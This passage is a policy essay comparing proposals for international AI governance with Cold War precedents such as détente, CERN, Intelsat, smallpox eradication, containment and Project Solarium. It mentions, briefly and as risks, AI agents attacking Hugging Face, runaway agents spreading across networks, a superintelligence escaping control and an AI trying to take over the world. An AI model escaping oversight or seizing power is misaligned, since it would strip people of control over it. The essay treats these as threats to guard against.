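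*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions. Kokotajlo expects bargaining to settle much of this. If a Chinese company tried a new training method that worried the Americans, the Americans might respond with tariffs or export controls, and would destroy data centres only if they were terrified. He has also said that the plan should perhaps have begun with American regulation, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing American research would slow China's too.

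The most detailed criticism is Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson. The tinder is the extra compute. He calculates that it would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take

365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033

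365 ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040

Larsen gives a factor of 6 for each tenfold change, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. That range would put the 2040 figure between about two hours and two and a half days. Extrapolating from one tenfold change to four is speculative, but any of these speeds would leave governments little time to detect a breach, let alone agree on a response.

Davidson is most worried that nobody would carry out the threat. Under MAD, governments refrain from attacking because they expect retaliation. Under Plan A, the government that has kept the deal must destroy the cheat's data centres knowing that it will then lose its own, so the fear of retaliation discourages enforcement as well as cheating. It would also have to destroy the cheat's factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

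China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American breach. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. If they destroyed each other's new data centres, both would fall back on chips held in storage, of which the United States would have 80 percent and China 8 percent. China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

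Kokotajlo replies that governments would act if they were frightened enough, and that if they were not that frightened, the danger would probably be smaller. This assumes their fears would be roughly accurate. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. The false alarm of 1983 is a strong argument against this, because such a system would remove the human judgement Petrov supplied.

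Davidson would rather stop the growth of compute at first and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo has some sympathy with this idea but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that existing safety methods might fail on new kinds of AI, and that plentiful compute would let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Davidson concedes that software would also leak to secret projects more easily. His best argument is that governments could build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones.

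### The argument from détente

Ferguson argued in June 2026 that the superpowers should stop relying on threats. Brinkmanship took the United States and the Soviet Union to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and the arms control talks and easing of tension known as détente came later. He wants the United States and China to reach détente without going through a similar crisis first.

Ferguson fears a crisis over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Anthropic's Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and he thinks China might reasonably fear an American cyberattack before it can catch up. China might then try to control Taiwan's chip industry, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist. He compares the American lead to the US atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but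 sees less restraint in Washington now. He also thinks the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race, since it spends more on interest than on defence and has used up many of its munitions in a war with Iran.

Ferguson proposes that companies stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, and that the American and Chinese governments prevent the spread of models as capable as Mythos, as the nuclear powers tried to prevent the spread of the bomb. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States, but he thinks China should negotiate before it catches up because being behind makes it vulnerable.

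But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build its own bomb, so the history only weakly supports his advice for China. Kokotajlo offers a different reason to expect China to want a deal, which is that it may realise it cannot catch up. If so, the side that is ahead might be harder to persuade, because it would see less need to stop.

The arms control of the 1970s also left large gaps. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added warheads. A limit on AI chips would have a similar weakness, because better software gets more out of each chip. In the 2025 essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They propose that a cartel of leading states and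 companies set standards that make military systems recognisable.

Time is also short. The first limits on missiles came ten years after the Cuban crisis, but Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others, including open-source developers, to match Mythos within six to eighteen months.

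## Projects owned by many countries: CERN, Intelsat and smallpox eradication

During the Cold War, governments sometimes dealt with a new technology or a common danger by running a project together. European countries built the physics laboratory CERN, the United States and its allies shared a satellite network called Intelsat, and both superpowers helped the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. Several AI proposals borrow the rules of CERN or Intelsat, and smallpox eradication is a standard example of rivals cooperating. CERN is the most popular model but a poor fit for frontier AI, because its members were not competing for anything the laboratory produced. Intelsat fits better, although it was a coalition against a rival that did not take part.

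### CERN

In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, to help European countries set up a laboratory that none of them could afford alone. Twelve countries signed its convention in 1953, and CERN opened near Geneva the next year. By 2025 it had 25 members.

CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of a yearly budget of more than a billion Swiss francs. Each country has one vote in the council, whatever it pays, and the council adopts budgets by a two-thirds majority. Under its convention CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results public. It also gave away the World Wide Web, which one of its programmers invented in 1989 to help physicists share documents.

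CERN has never had a monopoly, and American accelerators competed with it throughout the Cold War. It is also slow. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008.

### Intelsat

President Kennedy announced a global satellite system in May 1961, in the speech that proposed the Moon landing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States shared a network it could have built alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing an American system would have spoiled that. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their soil. And if the government did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably build a network that served only rich countries.

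In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors chosen by the president, to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT ran the system and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent.

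Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, which members estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought reports that the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent, because new members could take no more than 17 percent of the total. That minimum fits better with a starting share of 61 percent, the figure in other histories, since 61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6.

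Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members were deadlocked after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

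The Americans got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 percent, however much the country used the network, and COMSAT gradually gave up managing Intelsat. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took away much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed the main American reason for supporting it. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

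### Smallpox eradication

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox everywhere. The other members agreed, but the campaign had little money until 1967, when an intensified programme began under an American doctor, D. A. Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supported the work in 20 countries of West and Central Africa.

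Health workers at first tried to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each population. If one patient infects about five people where nobody is immune, then after a share *v* of the population has been vaccinated the number is

5 × (1 − *v*)

which falls below 1, so that the disease dies out, when *v* exceeds 80 percent. But a country could reach that average and still have outbreaks among the people its vaccinators had missed. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor who was short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria, had his team search for cases and vaccinate the people around each one. The team then had to protect four fifths of the few dozen people a patient might infect, rather than four fifths of the country. This method, surveillance and containment, worked so well that it replaced mass vaccination as the core of the campaign.

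The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. International commissions checked the remaining countries, and the WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The intensified programme cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two thirds.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" has at least three meanings. European politicians mostly use it to mean research capacity. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to pool Europe's AI resources, as CERN had done for physics.

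Others want a shared laboratory for AI safety. Lewis Ho and colleagues described one in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that would give researchers from many countries plenty of compute and access to advanced models. This proposal is the one most like CERN, because the findings would be worth publishing and companies have limited reason to pay for them. However, the laboratory would need access to models that companies guard closely, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

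Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most ambitious version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could continue elsewhere. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed buildings, an isolated network, security clearances and a global cap on compute. The cap is meant to let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone.

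MAGIC would be owned by many countries, as CERN is, but the two have little else in common. CERN publishes its results and lets anyone compete with it, while MAGIC would keep secrets and forbid competition. It is closer to the international authority in the Baruch Plan, and it would face the same difficulty of getting rivals to give up their own programmes. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, and offer MAGIC as a positive vision of what could follow one. That is a fair way to start a discussion, but feasibility is the hardest part of the problem. Governments that could enforce the cap would already have much of the safety MAGIC is meant to provide. Without enforcement, MAGIC would be competing with other developers.

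Allowing narrow AI also does little for the companies that would lose most, because they earn their money from general-purpose models. CERN's founders, by contrast, never had to close a profitable industry.

### What Europe had built by late 2026

The European Commission has attached the CERN label to AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, which would total at least 600,000.

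The announced cost of Europe's seven planned AI gigafactories is €30 billion, about a twentieth of what the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that governments would provide about a third and private investors the rest. But only about €1 billion of EU money was firm, and member states were expected to match it. The public money would pay for computing time, which 18 member states had agreed to buy jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

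In October the EU moved the deadline for bids to 3 December after receiving no offers (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no*, 2026). In November it gave bidders for up to four of the sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one group planning to bid, which includes Nokia and the telecoms company Telia. Still, nobody had started building a site under the scheme, and the original aim of having the sites running by mid-2028 looked doubtful.

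Europe's existing facilities, 19 "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, were smaller. The most powerful EuroHPC machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

A separate programme called RAISE gives scientists access to AI. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports €107 million in initial funding and more than €3 billion a year by 2028, though the larger figure appears to be a target for all AI research in the EU's main science programme. Companies including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have pledged support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). CERN has also joined, and plans to build a physics model with Mistral, trained on billions of simulated particle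 collisions. Constantin (2026), in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, found no published budget for the model.

None of this is a CERN for frontier AI. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the gigafactory tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Private consortia would therefore run the sites, and governments would be among their customers. That arrangement makes sense because AI has paying customers, unlike CERN's discoveries.

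### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN as a model because Intelsat dealt with a technology that was valuable both commercially and strategically. The philosopher William MacAskill turned the idea into a design, with draft treaty text, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the gains would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from limiting the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control over the chips and model weights. When he posted the design in January 2026 as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he called it work in progress on research he did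 not plan to continue.

Forethought discusses three main differences between satellites and AGI. The first is that AGI matters far more to armed forces, so the United States would be less willing to share it. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few close allies, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners, and giving other members less. The second is that private companies lead in AI, whereas the American government controlled every rocket that could launch a satellite. Forethought responds that governments will probably become more involved as costs and dangers grow, though nobody can say when. The third difference strengthens the allies' position, because the United States led in satellites by itself but its AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

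These are reasonable answers about whether allies could work together, but they are less useful for judging what China would do. Intelsat left out the Soviet Union, which set up a small rival network in 1971 and was no weaker militarily for being excluded. China, by contrast, might see an American-led AGI monopoly as a threat to its survival. Forethought recognises that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, as in RAND's co-development strategy, but a larger group would be slower to agree and harder to trust with secrets.

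The American motive has also changed. Kennedy's government thought sharing would win over other countries, while President Trump has rejected even a voluntary slowdown. MacAskill suggests that the United States might join to share the costs, but American companies have so far raised enormous sums without money from allied governments.

### Who could block what

Suppose eight countries form an AGI consortium and divide 100 votes by how much computing each uses:

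- United States: 55
- Japan: 10
- Britain: 9
- Germany: 6
- Netherlands: 6
- France: 5
- South Korea: 5
- Canada: 4

They adopt Intelsat's interim rules and treat any new frontier training run as an important decision. Later they move to permanent terms, which cap the United States at 40 votes and raise every other country's votes by a third. Intelsat's permanent rules required either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the agreement of all but three members.

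| Decision | What it takes to pass | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, interim rules | More than 50 votes | The United States alone |
| Important, interim rules | American votes plus 12.5 | The United States alone, or the four European members with Japan |
| Important, after 60 days' deadlock | American votes plus 8.5 | The United States alone, or the four Europeans with Japan and one other ally |
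| Important, permanent rules | Two thirds of votes from four members, or any five members | The United States with any three allies, or the four Europeans alone |

Under the interim rules, Europe's 26 votes are not enough to stop a training run, because Japan, South Korea and Canada can supply 19 in support. If Japan joins the Europeans, only South Korea and Canada's 9 votes remain and the proposal fails. After 60 days, those 9 votes are enough to pass it. Under the permanent rules, the four Europeans have almost 35 votes, just over a third, and can block a run by themselves. The United States also loses its veto, and five allies could approve a run that it opposed.

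The allies would gain this power only after several years, by which time the consortium might already have built AGI. The United States accepted a similar trade in 1964 because it cared most about early decisions and expected its technical lead to shrink. A country that expected AI to widen its lead would have less reason to keep such a promise.

Voting rights would also mean little if one member could seize the project. If all the data centres were in the United States, an American president could ignore the vote and keep training. MacAskill therefore proposes dividing control over the chips and weights. Forethought lists enforcement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage as an unsolved problem.

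### Shareholders instead of governments

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a model in which one or more companies develop AI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules or form a partnership with the companies. The companies would have stronger internal governance and better protection against expropriation. Countries could add international agreements where desirable and feasible. Bostrom compares the model with the three main alternatives.

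| Model | Owner | Who decides | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | That government | Whatever it chooses to share |
| CERN | Member states | Members, with one vote each | A vote and open results |
| Intelsat | Members that invest | Members, with votes weighted by use | Service, profits and a limited say |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Companies, under the host government's rules | A share of the profits |

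Bostrom considers his model very imperfect but more inclusive and practical than the others, especially if AGI is near, because governments would not have to create a new institution in a hurry. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that he also considers it robust, since it relies on property rights, which people have tested for centuries, rather than newly designed rules.

Part of the model already exists, because foreign investors, including funds owned by Gulf states, hold stakes in American AI companies. But investors can share in the profits without having control. If a country's citizens owned 3 percent of a company worth $10 trillion, they would have $300 billion at stake but almost no influence over whether the company trained a dangerous model. Critics have asked what would stop a company, or its AI, from trying to take over the world. Bostrom replies that the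 government would still regulate the companies. Safety would then depend on one host government. The foreigners' property would too, because courts have never had to protect shareholders from a state that believed it was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### A danger from which hardly anyone profits

No country earned money from smallpox, and any country that still had it could spread it to others. Rich countries that had already eliminated the disease paid for vaccination and border checks every year, so eradication saved them money. The virus was also unusually easy to fight because it infected only people, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave years of protection.

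While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, a secret Soviet programme was turning the virus into a weapon, which became more dangerous as countries stopped vaccinating. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against the disease because neither had to reveal or give up its military research, whereas a limit on frontier AI would require them to do so.

Advanced AI also brings its developers large profits while spreading much of the risk to everyone else, and researchers have no equivalent of the vaccine. The comparison with smallpox is better for narrower dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens or runaway agents that spread across computer networks. Governments have little to gain from letting those spread, and they could help one another find and contain an outbreak without first agreeing on who should build AGI. Foege's method would be a sensible guide because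 it directs limited resources to where outbreaks have appeared, but it would fail against a system that could spread everywhere before anyone noticed the first case.

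## Containment and the Marshall Plan: whether one overall strategy is needed

Containment, the American policy of limiting Soviet power without a third world war, was a grand strategy, whereas the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the smallpox campaign each had a single task. The policy lasted from about 1947 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and it ended much as its first author had hoped. That makes it the best precedent for people who want one overall strategy for advanced AI. But presidents changed it so much that some scholars doubt it was ever a single strategy.

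### Kennan's telegram

In early 1946 officials in Washington asked the embassy in Moscow why the Soviet Union would not join the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. George Kennan, then in charge of the embassy, replied on 22 February with a telegram of more than 5,000 words. He argued that concessions would not win over Soviet leaders, because they needed a hostile outside world to justify their rule. But he thought they would usually back down when they met firm resistance. In July 1947 he published a fuller argument under the pseudonym "X". He wrote that if the United States patiently contained Soviet expansion, the Soviet system might eventually mellow or break up.

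Officials had been treating quarrels over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe as separate problems, and Kennan gave them a single explanation for all three. He said little about budgets, weapons or alliances, which Washington worked out piecemeal. In March 1947, for example, President Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey because Britain could no longer afford to support them.

Kennan counted five regions with enough industry to fight a modern war: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley and its surroundings, Japan and the Soviet Union. He thought the United States would be safe enough if the Soviets controlled only their own region, so he did not want to resist communism everywhere.

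### The Marshall Plan and its matching funds

Western Europe needed American food, fuel and machinery in 1947 but had few dollars to buy them. That June, Secretary of State George Marshall offered help if European governments would draw up a joint programme. Congress approved the aid in April 1948, soon after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. By 1952 the United States had provided about $13 billion, mostly as grants. That was a little over 1 percent of American GDP a year, about half the share of GDP that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

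Recipients promised to stabilize their currencies, lower trade barriers and put up matching funds. Suppose a French farmer bought a $2,000 American tractor. The United States paid the manufacturer in dollars, while the farmer paid in francs, which went into a special French government account. The Americans kept about 5 percent of the francs, or $100 worth, for their own expenses, and the French government could spend the rest on projects the Americans approved. Accounts like this one had taken in more than $8.6 billion by 1952. France put much of its share into industry and power supplies, while Britain used nearly all of its share to pay off government debt.

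Economic historians disagree about how much the Marshall Plan achieved. Alan Milward argued that Europe's recovery was under way before the aid arrived. Brad DeLong and Barry Eichengreen think the aid was too small to explain the boom that followed, but that its conditions pushed governments towards stable currencies and open trade.

If DeLong and Eichengreen are right, the conditions attached to Marshall aid are the part of the plan most worth copying for AI. A country that shared computing power with others, as *Chips for Peace* proposes, could require each recipient to spend a matching sum on its own safety inspectors. It would have less leverage than the United States had under the Marshall Plan, though, because private companies own most of the computing power and a government that disliked the terms might buy chips from China.

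### NSC-68 and the changing meaning of containment

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and communists won the civil war in China in 1949, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. *America's Cold Warrior* explains that the work went to the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, partly because the National Security Council had few staff of its own. Paul Nitze had just replaced Kennan as director of the planning staff. Their report of April 1950, known as NSC-68, treated a communist gain anywhere as a defeat for the United States and called for a rapid military build-up. It included no cost estimate, and Truman hesitated to fund it until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. Military spending then nearly quadrupled in three years. Kennan thought NSC-68 exaggerated the danger of a Soviet attack and relied too heavily on arms.

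Gavin (2020) points out in *Blame It on the Blob?* that experts often treat containment as the gold standard of grand strategy, even though it was in ruins by the end of 1950. Assessments of a strategy can change greatly between its fourth year and its fortieth.

In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), the historian John Lewis Gaddis found that presidents alternated between two approaches to containment. In one, the United States matched Soviet pressure wherever it appeared. In the other, it chose the places and methods that suited it best.

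| Period | Where to resist | Main means | View of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennan, 1947–49 | The main industrial regions | Economic aid | Limited |
| NSC-68, 1950–53 | Everywhere | Large conventional and nuclear forces | The economy can support far more |
| Eisenhower, 1953–61 | Where and how the United States chooses | Nuclear threats, alliances, covert action | Limited |
| Kennedy and Johnson, 1961–69 | Everywhere | Forces for every kind of war | The economy can support more |
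| Détente, 1969–79 | Where it matters most | Negotiation, arms limits, ties with China | Limited |

Gaddis thought these shifts came more from American politics and economics than from Soviet actions. Presidents who believed the economy could support a much bigger military budget promised to resist everywhere, and the others had to choose where to resist. So although the aim lasted four decades, the strategy rarely lasted longer than the administration that adopted it.

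### Project Solarium

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. Eisenhower's officials disagreed about what to do next. His party had campaigned on freeing eastern Europe from Soviet control, but he also wanted to cut spending. That summer he had three teams each prepare the best case for a different strategy. Hudson's *Solarium at 70* describes how they worked in the basement of the National War College, under the cover of a "round table seminar".

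Kennan led Team A, which argued for continuing containment at a cost the country could bear. Team B, under Major General James McCormack, wanted to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if the Soviets crossed it. Team C, under Admiral Richard Conolly, wanted to roll Soviet power back. Eisenhower had approved a list of recommended members that put Nitze, the main author of NSC-68, under Kennan, the document's leading critic. But the State Department's record of the final meeting does not list Nitze among Team A's members.

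The teams' most useful disagreement was over whether time favoured the United States. According to *Project Solarium III*, Team A thought it did politically and economically, though not in nuclear weapons, while Team C thought the country was steadily losing ground. A government has more reason to act soon if it expects to grow weaker than if it expects to grow stronger.

On 16 July the teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials. Council staff then summarised the arguments, and members of each team agreed to the summaries (Lay, 1953, *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*). In October the National Security Council (1953) adopted a new policy, NSC 162/2, at a meeting attended by the Treasury secretary, the budget director and the president's chief economic adviser.

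NSC 162/2 kept Kennan's containment but relied more on nuclear threats. An official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986) describes a shift from balanced conventional forces towards atomic striking power. The National Park Service puts the American arsenal at about a thousand nuclear weapons in 1953 and more than eighteen thousand when Eisenhower left office in 1961. The policy did hold costs down, and defence spending fell from about 14 percent of GDP to about 9 percent.

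It is hard to know how much the exercise changed Eisenhower's mind. He had doubted that the United States could free eastern Europe without a war, and some historians think he used Solarium to put an end to an idea he already disliked. Even so, the supporters of rollback made their full case, and the president heard the drawbacks of each strategy before he chose.

### The case for one AI strategy

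In 2025 a group of researchers in the effective altruism movement called for a grand or macro strategy against AI risk. They compared AI governance to a network of computers with no operating system, because technical researchers, lawyers and ethicists each work on their own part and nobody is responsible for spotting duplication or gaps.

Advocates of an overall strategy argued that unplanned coordination works only when the goal is simple and mistakes show up quickly. Satellite operators, for example, avoid collisions without a grand strategy because a crash would destroy their own satellites. An AI developer that cuts corners, however, may keep the profits while everyone shares the risk, and the first serious mistake may be impossible to correct.

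They also expected that, without a strategy, people would work on visible problems such as biased models and neglect long-term control. Organisations would agree on ethical principles too vague to bind anyone, and researchers would celebrate progress in understanding models while the models improved faster than the rules for them.

The nuclear record only partly supports the claim about unplanned coordination. The superpowers signed no treaty limiting their arsenals until 1972, and deterrence held without one, but explicit agreements such as the hotline and the test bans made their rivalry less dangerous.

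The failures cited are real, but the lack of an overall strategy may not have caused them. Companies and governments often settle for vague principles because their interests conflict. Conflicting interests also defeated the Baruch Plan, which was a detailed strategy. Containment is better evidence that an overall strategy is needed, since Kennan's telegram helped officials connect disputes they had been handling separately.

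One very demanding definition of a complete strategy requires it to tell each member of a coalition what to do in every possible situation. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations, so a coalition of ten members would need 10,240 instructions. Containment was far less detailed, and worked more like a short list of priorities that officials interpreted as events arose.

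### Five principles and a list of successes

The same researchers proposed five principles for planners, drawing partly on the nineteenth-century Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. Containment followed them unevenly.

| Principle | What planners should do | What happened under containment |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Expect simple things to go wrong | The United States left South Korea outside its declared defence line in January 1950, then went to war there in June |
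| Reciprocal effect | Expect every move to change what rivals do | Kennan foresaw that the Soviets might refuse Marshall aid, but the plan also hastened the division of Europe |
| Unity of purpose | Keep everyone working towards one aim | Officials agreed on limiting Soviet power but fought over how to do it |
| Resource management | Balance present needs against reserves | NSC-68 set no budget; Eisenhower imposed one |
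| Adaptability | Change the methods and keep the aim | Presidents did this repeatedly |

Reciprocal effect seems the most useful of the five principles for AI, because a plan for an American crash programme must account for how China would respond. Adaptability fits containment best but gives planners the least guidance, because almost any policy that survives for forty years has adapted, and the principle does not help officials tell a wise change from one made out of fear.

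The researchers concluded that strategies failed because planners neglected one or more of the five principles. This claim is hard to disprove, because anyone who knows that a plan failed can usually find some friction its planners missed. A better test would be to score several plans on the principles without knowing how they turned out.

Most of the researchers' examples are successes, including the Marshall Plan, Apollo, smallpox eradication and the operating system Linux, so the list has the same selection bias as most lists of crash programmes. Some of the successes also owed little to an overall plan. Linus Torvalds started Linux as a hobby in 1991, sixteen years before companies set up the Linux Foundation to coordinate the work. Containment failed terribly in Vietnam, where American leaders fought largely because they believed they had to resist communism there.

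### The case against grand strategy

In "The End of Grand Strategy" (2020), the political scientists Daniel Drezner, Ronald Krebs and Randall Schweller argue that the United States should stop trying to have a grand strategy, because global power is too dispersed and American politics too divided for any strategy to last. They want to give regional commanders, envoys and specialists more authority, and to develop policy through small steps and trial and error. Krebs adds in *Pluralism, Populism, and the Impossibility of Grand Strategy* that a country without a shared national story can still announce a strategy, but will struggle to mobilise people behind it or keep to it.

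Drezner and his colleagues defended their view in an exchange with Gavin and Steinberg (2020), *Foreign Policy Needs a Road Map*. They described Franklin Roosevelt as an improviser. They called early Cold War policy a triumph but argued that it looks coherent only in retrospect. They also argued that grand strategies helped lead Europe into the First World War and the United States into Iraq.

The political scientist Ionut Popescu reached a similar conclusion by comparing presidents. He found that those who used "emergent strategy", a term from business studies for a strategy that develops as people learn, generally did better than those who followed a plan. He put Truman mainly in the emergent group, even though Truman's administration produced both the Marshall Plan and NSC-68.

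In *Does Grand Strategy Matter?*, Kirss finds Popescu's argument broadly sound but his evidence weak. Advocates of grand strategy also allow for adjustment, so their position is hard to distinguish from Popescu's. Success is hard to measure, and luck, technology or domestic politics might explain it. Nobody can say what Truman would have done with a firmer plan, or whether it would have worked better.

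Making strategy also leads governments to inflate threats and take on too much, according to an argument by Krebs and David Edelstein summarised in The National Interest's *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos*. NSC-68 is a good example. *The Return of Statecraft* (2022) argues for agility over elaborate plans, and notes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned an American strategy meant to concentrate on China.

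### Replies to the sceptics

Gavin and Steinberg answer that officials cannot delegate choices between conflicting goals unless someone has said which goals matter most. If Saudi Arabia asks for help in Yemen, a regional commander has to weigh an ally's trust against a humanitarian disaster, and local knowledge isn't enough to decide between them. A published strategy also gives Congress and voters something definite to argue about.

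Kuehn (2020), in *Revisiting Grand Strategy*, suspects that Drezner and his colleagues were really regretting the loss of one strategy, American leadership of an open world order, and had overlooked alternatives such as a more restrained foreign policy. Ehrhardt and Ryan (2020) take the modest position stated in their title, *Grand Strategy Is No Silver Bullet, But It Is Indispensable*. *Best Practices in Grand Strategy Design* (2025) proposes a five-step method meant to make strategy design more disciplined. The steps include choosing core goals, analysing the obstacles and explaining why the proposed actions should overcome them.

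The replies argue persuasively for setting priorities, but less so for writing detailed plans. Drezner and his colleagues can accept that someone must rank the goals and still doubt that a document written in advance will survive a change of president.

Trial and error is riskier with AI than in most foreign policy. Officials could learn from the agents that attacked Hugging Face because the damage was small, but they might not get the chance to learn from a superintelligence that escaped control. That is a good reason to set a few limits in advance, such as requiring outside tests before any company builds a particular capability, but not to commit to one complete plan, since a wrong plan could also do permanent harm.

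### Who would carry out an AI strategy

Even a good strategy for AI might have nobody able to carry it out. Truman could give orders to his own departments and offer his allies money and military protection. No one has similar authority over the United States, China, several competing companies and thousands of researchers who can change employers. An outside opponent also helped hold the containment coalition together, while a strategy to prevent loss of control over AI would need the main rivals to cooperate.

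An American president could do more at home than President Trump has chosen to. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under that approach, each company can stop following the strategy when it becomes expensive.

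Advocates can reply that a coalition does not need a commander. The Marshall Plan's recipients kept their own governments and often ignored American advice, but the aid and the conditions attached to it gave them reasons to cooperate. Governments could similarly make safety audits a condition of public contracts, insurance or access to chips. Such conditions could coordinate companies within an alliance, but they would do less to restrain China, which has its own companies and a growing chip industry.

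### What a Solarium exercise for AI would decide

A Solarium for AI would need teams that sincerely argued for different strategies, such as racing for dominance, pacing development with rivals, a verified moratorium, and threats of sabotage. The teams should all work from the same intelligence so that the president can tell disagreements about strategy from disagreements about facts.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests three questions for testing any AI strategy: whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible futures, and every team could show how its strategy would perform in all of them. A race for dominance might look good if breakthroughs are hard to copy, but the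 lead it produces might be wasted if they are easy to copy. A strategy that works tolerably well in six futures may be a better choice than one that works very well in two and fails in the rest.

The teams would also have to say whether delay would help or hurt their side, as Teams A and C did in 1953. Delay would help alignment researchers, but also rivals. Each team should estimate what its plan would cost, name the laws it needs, and state what evidence would make it abandon the plan. The president would then have to decide who could order a halt, how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and which irreversible steps to avoid.

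Several efforts in 2025 and 2026 included parts of a Solarium-style exercise. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues had participants respond to a sudden crisis under a simulated national security adviser. That tests judgement under pressure, whereas Solarium gave rival teams weeks to build their cases. RAND's later Freedom of Action paper compared seven strategies, but RAND wrote it for the government, and no president had to hear the arguments.

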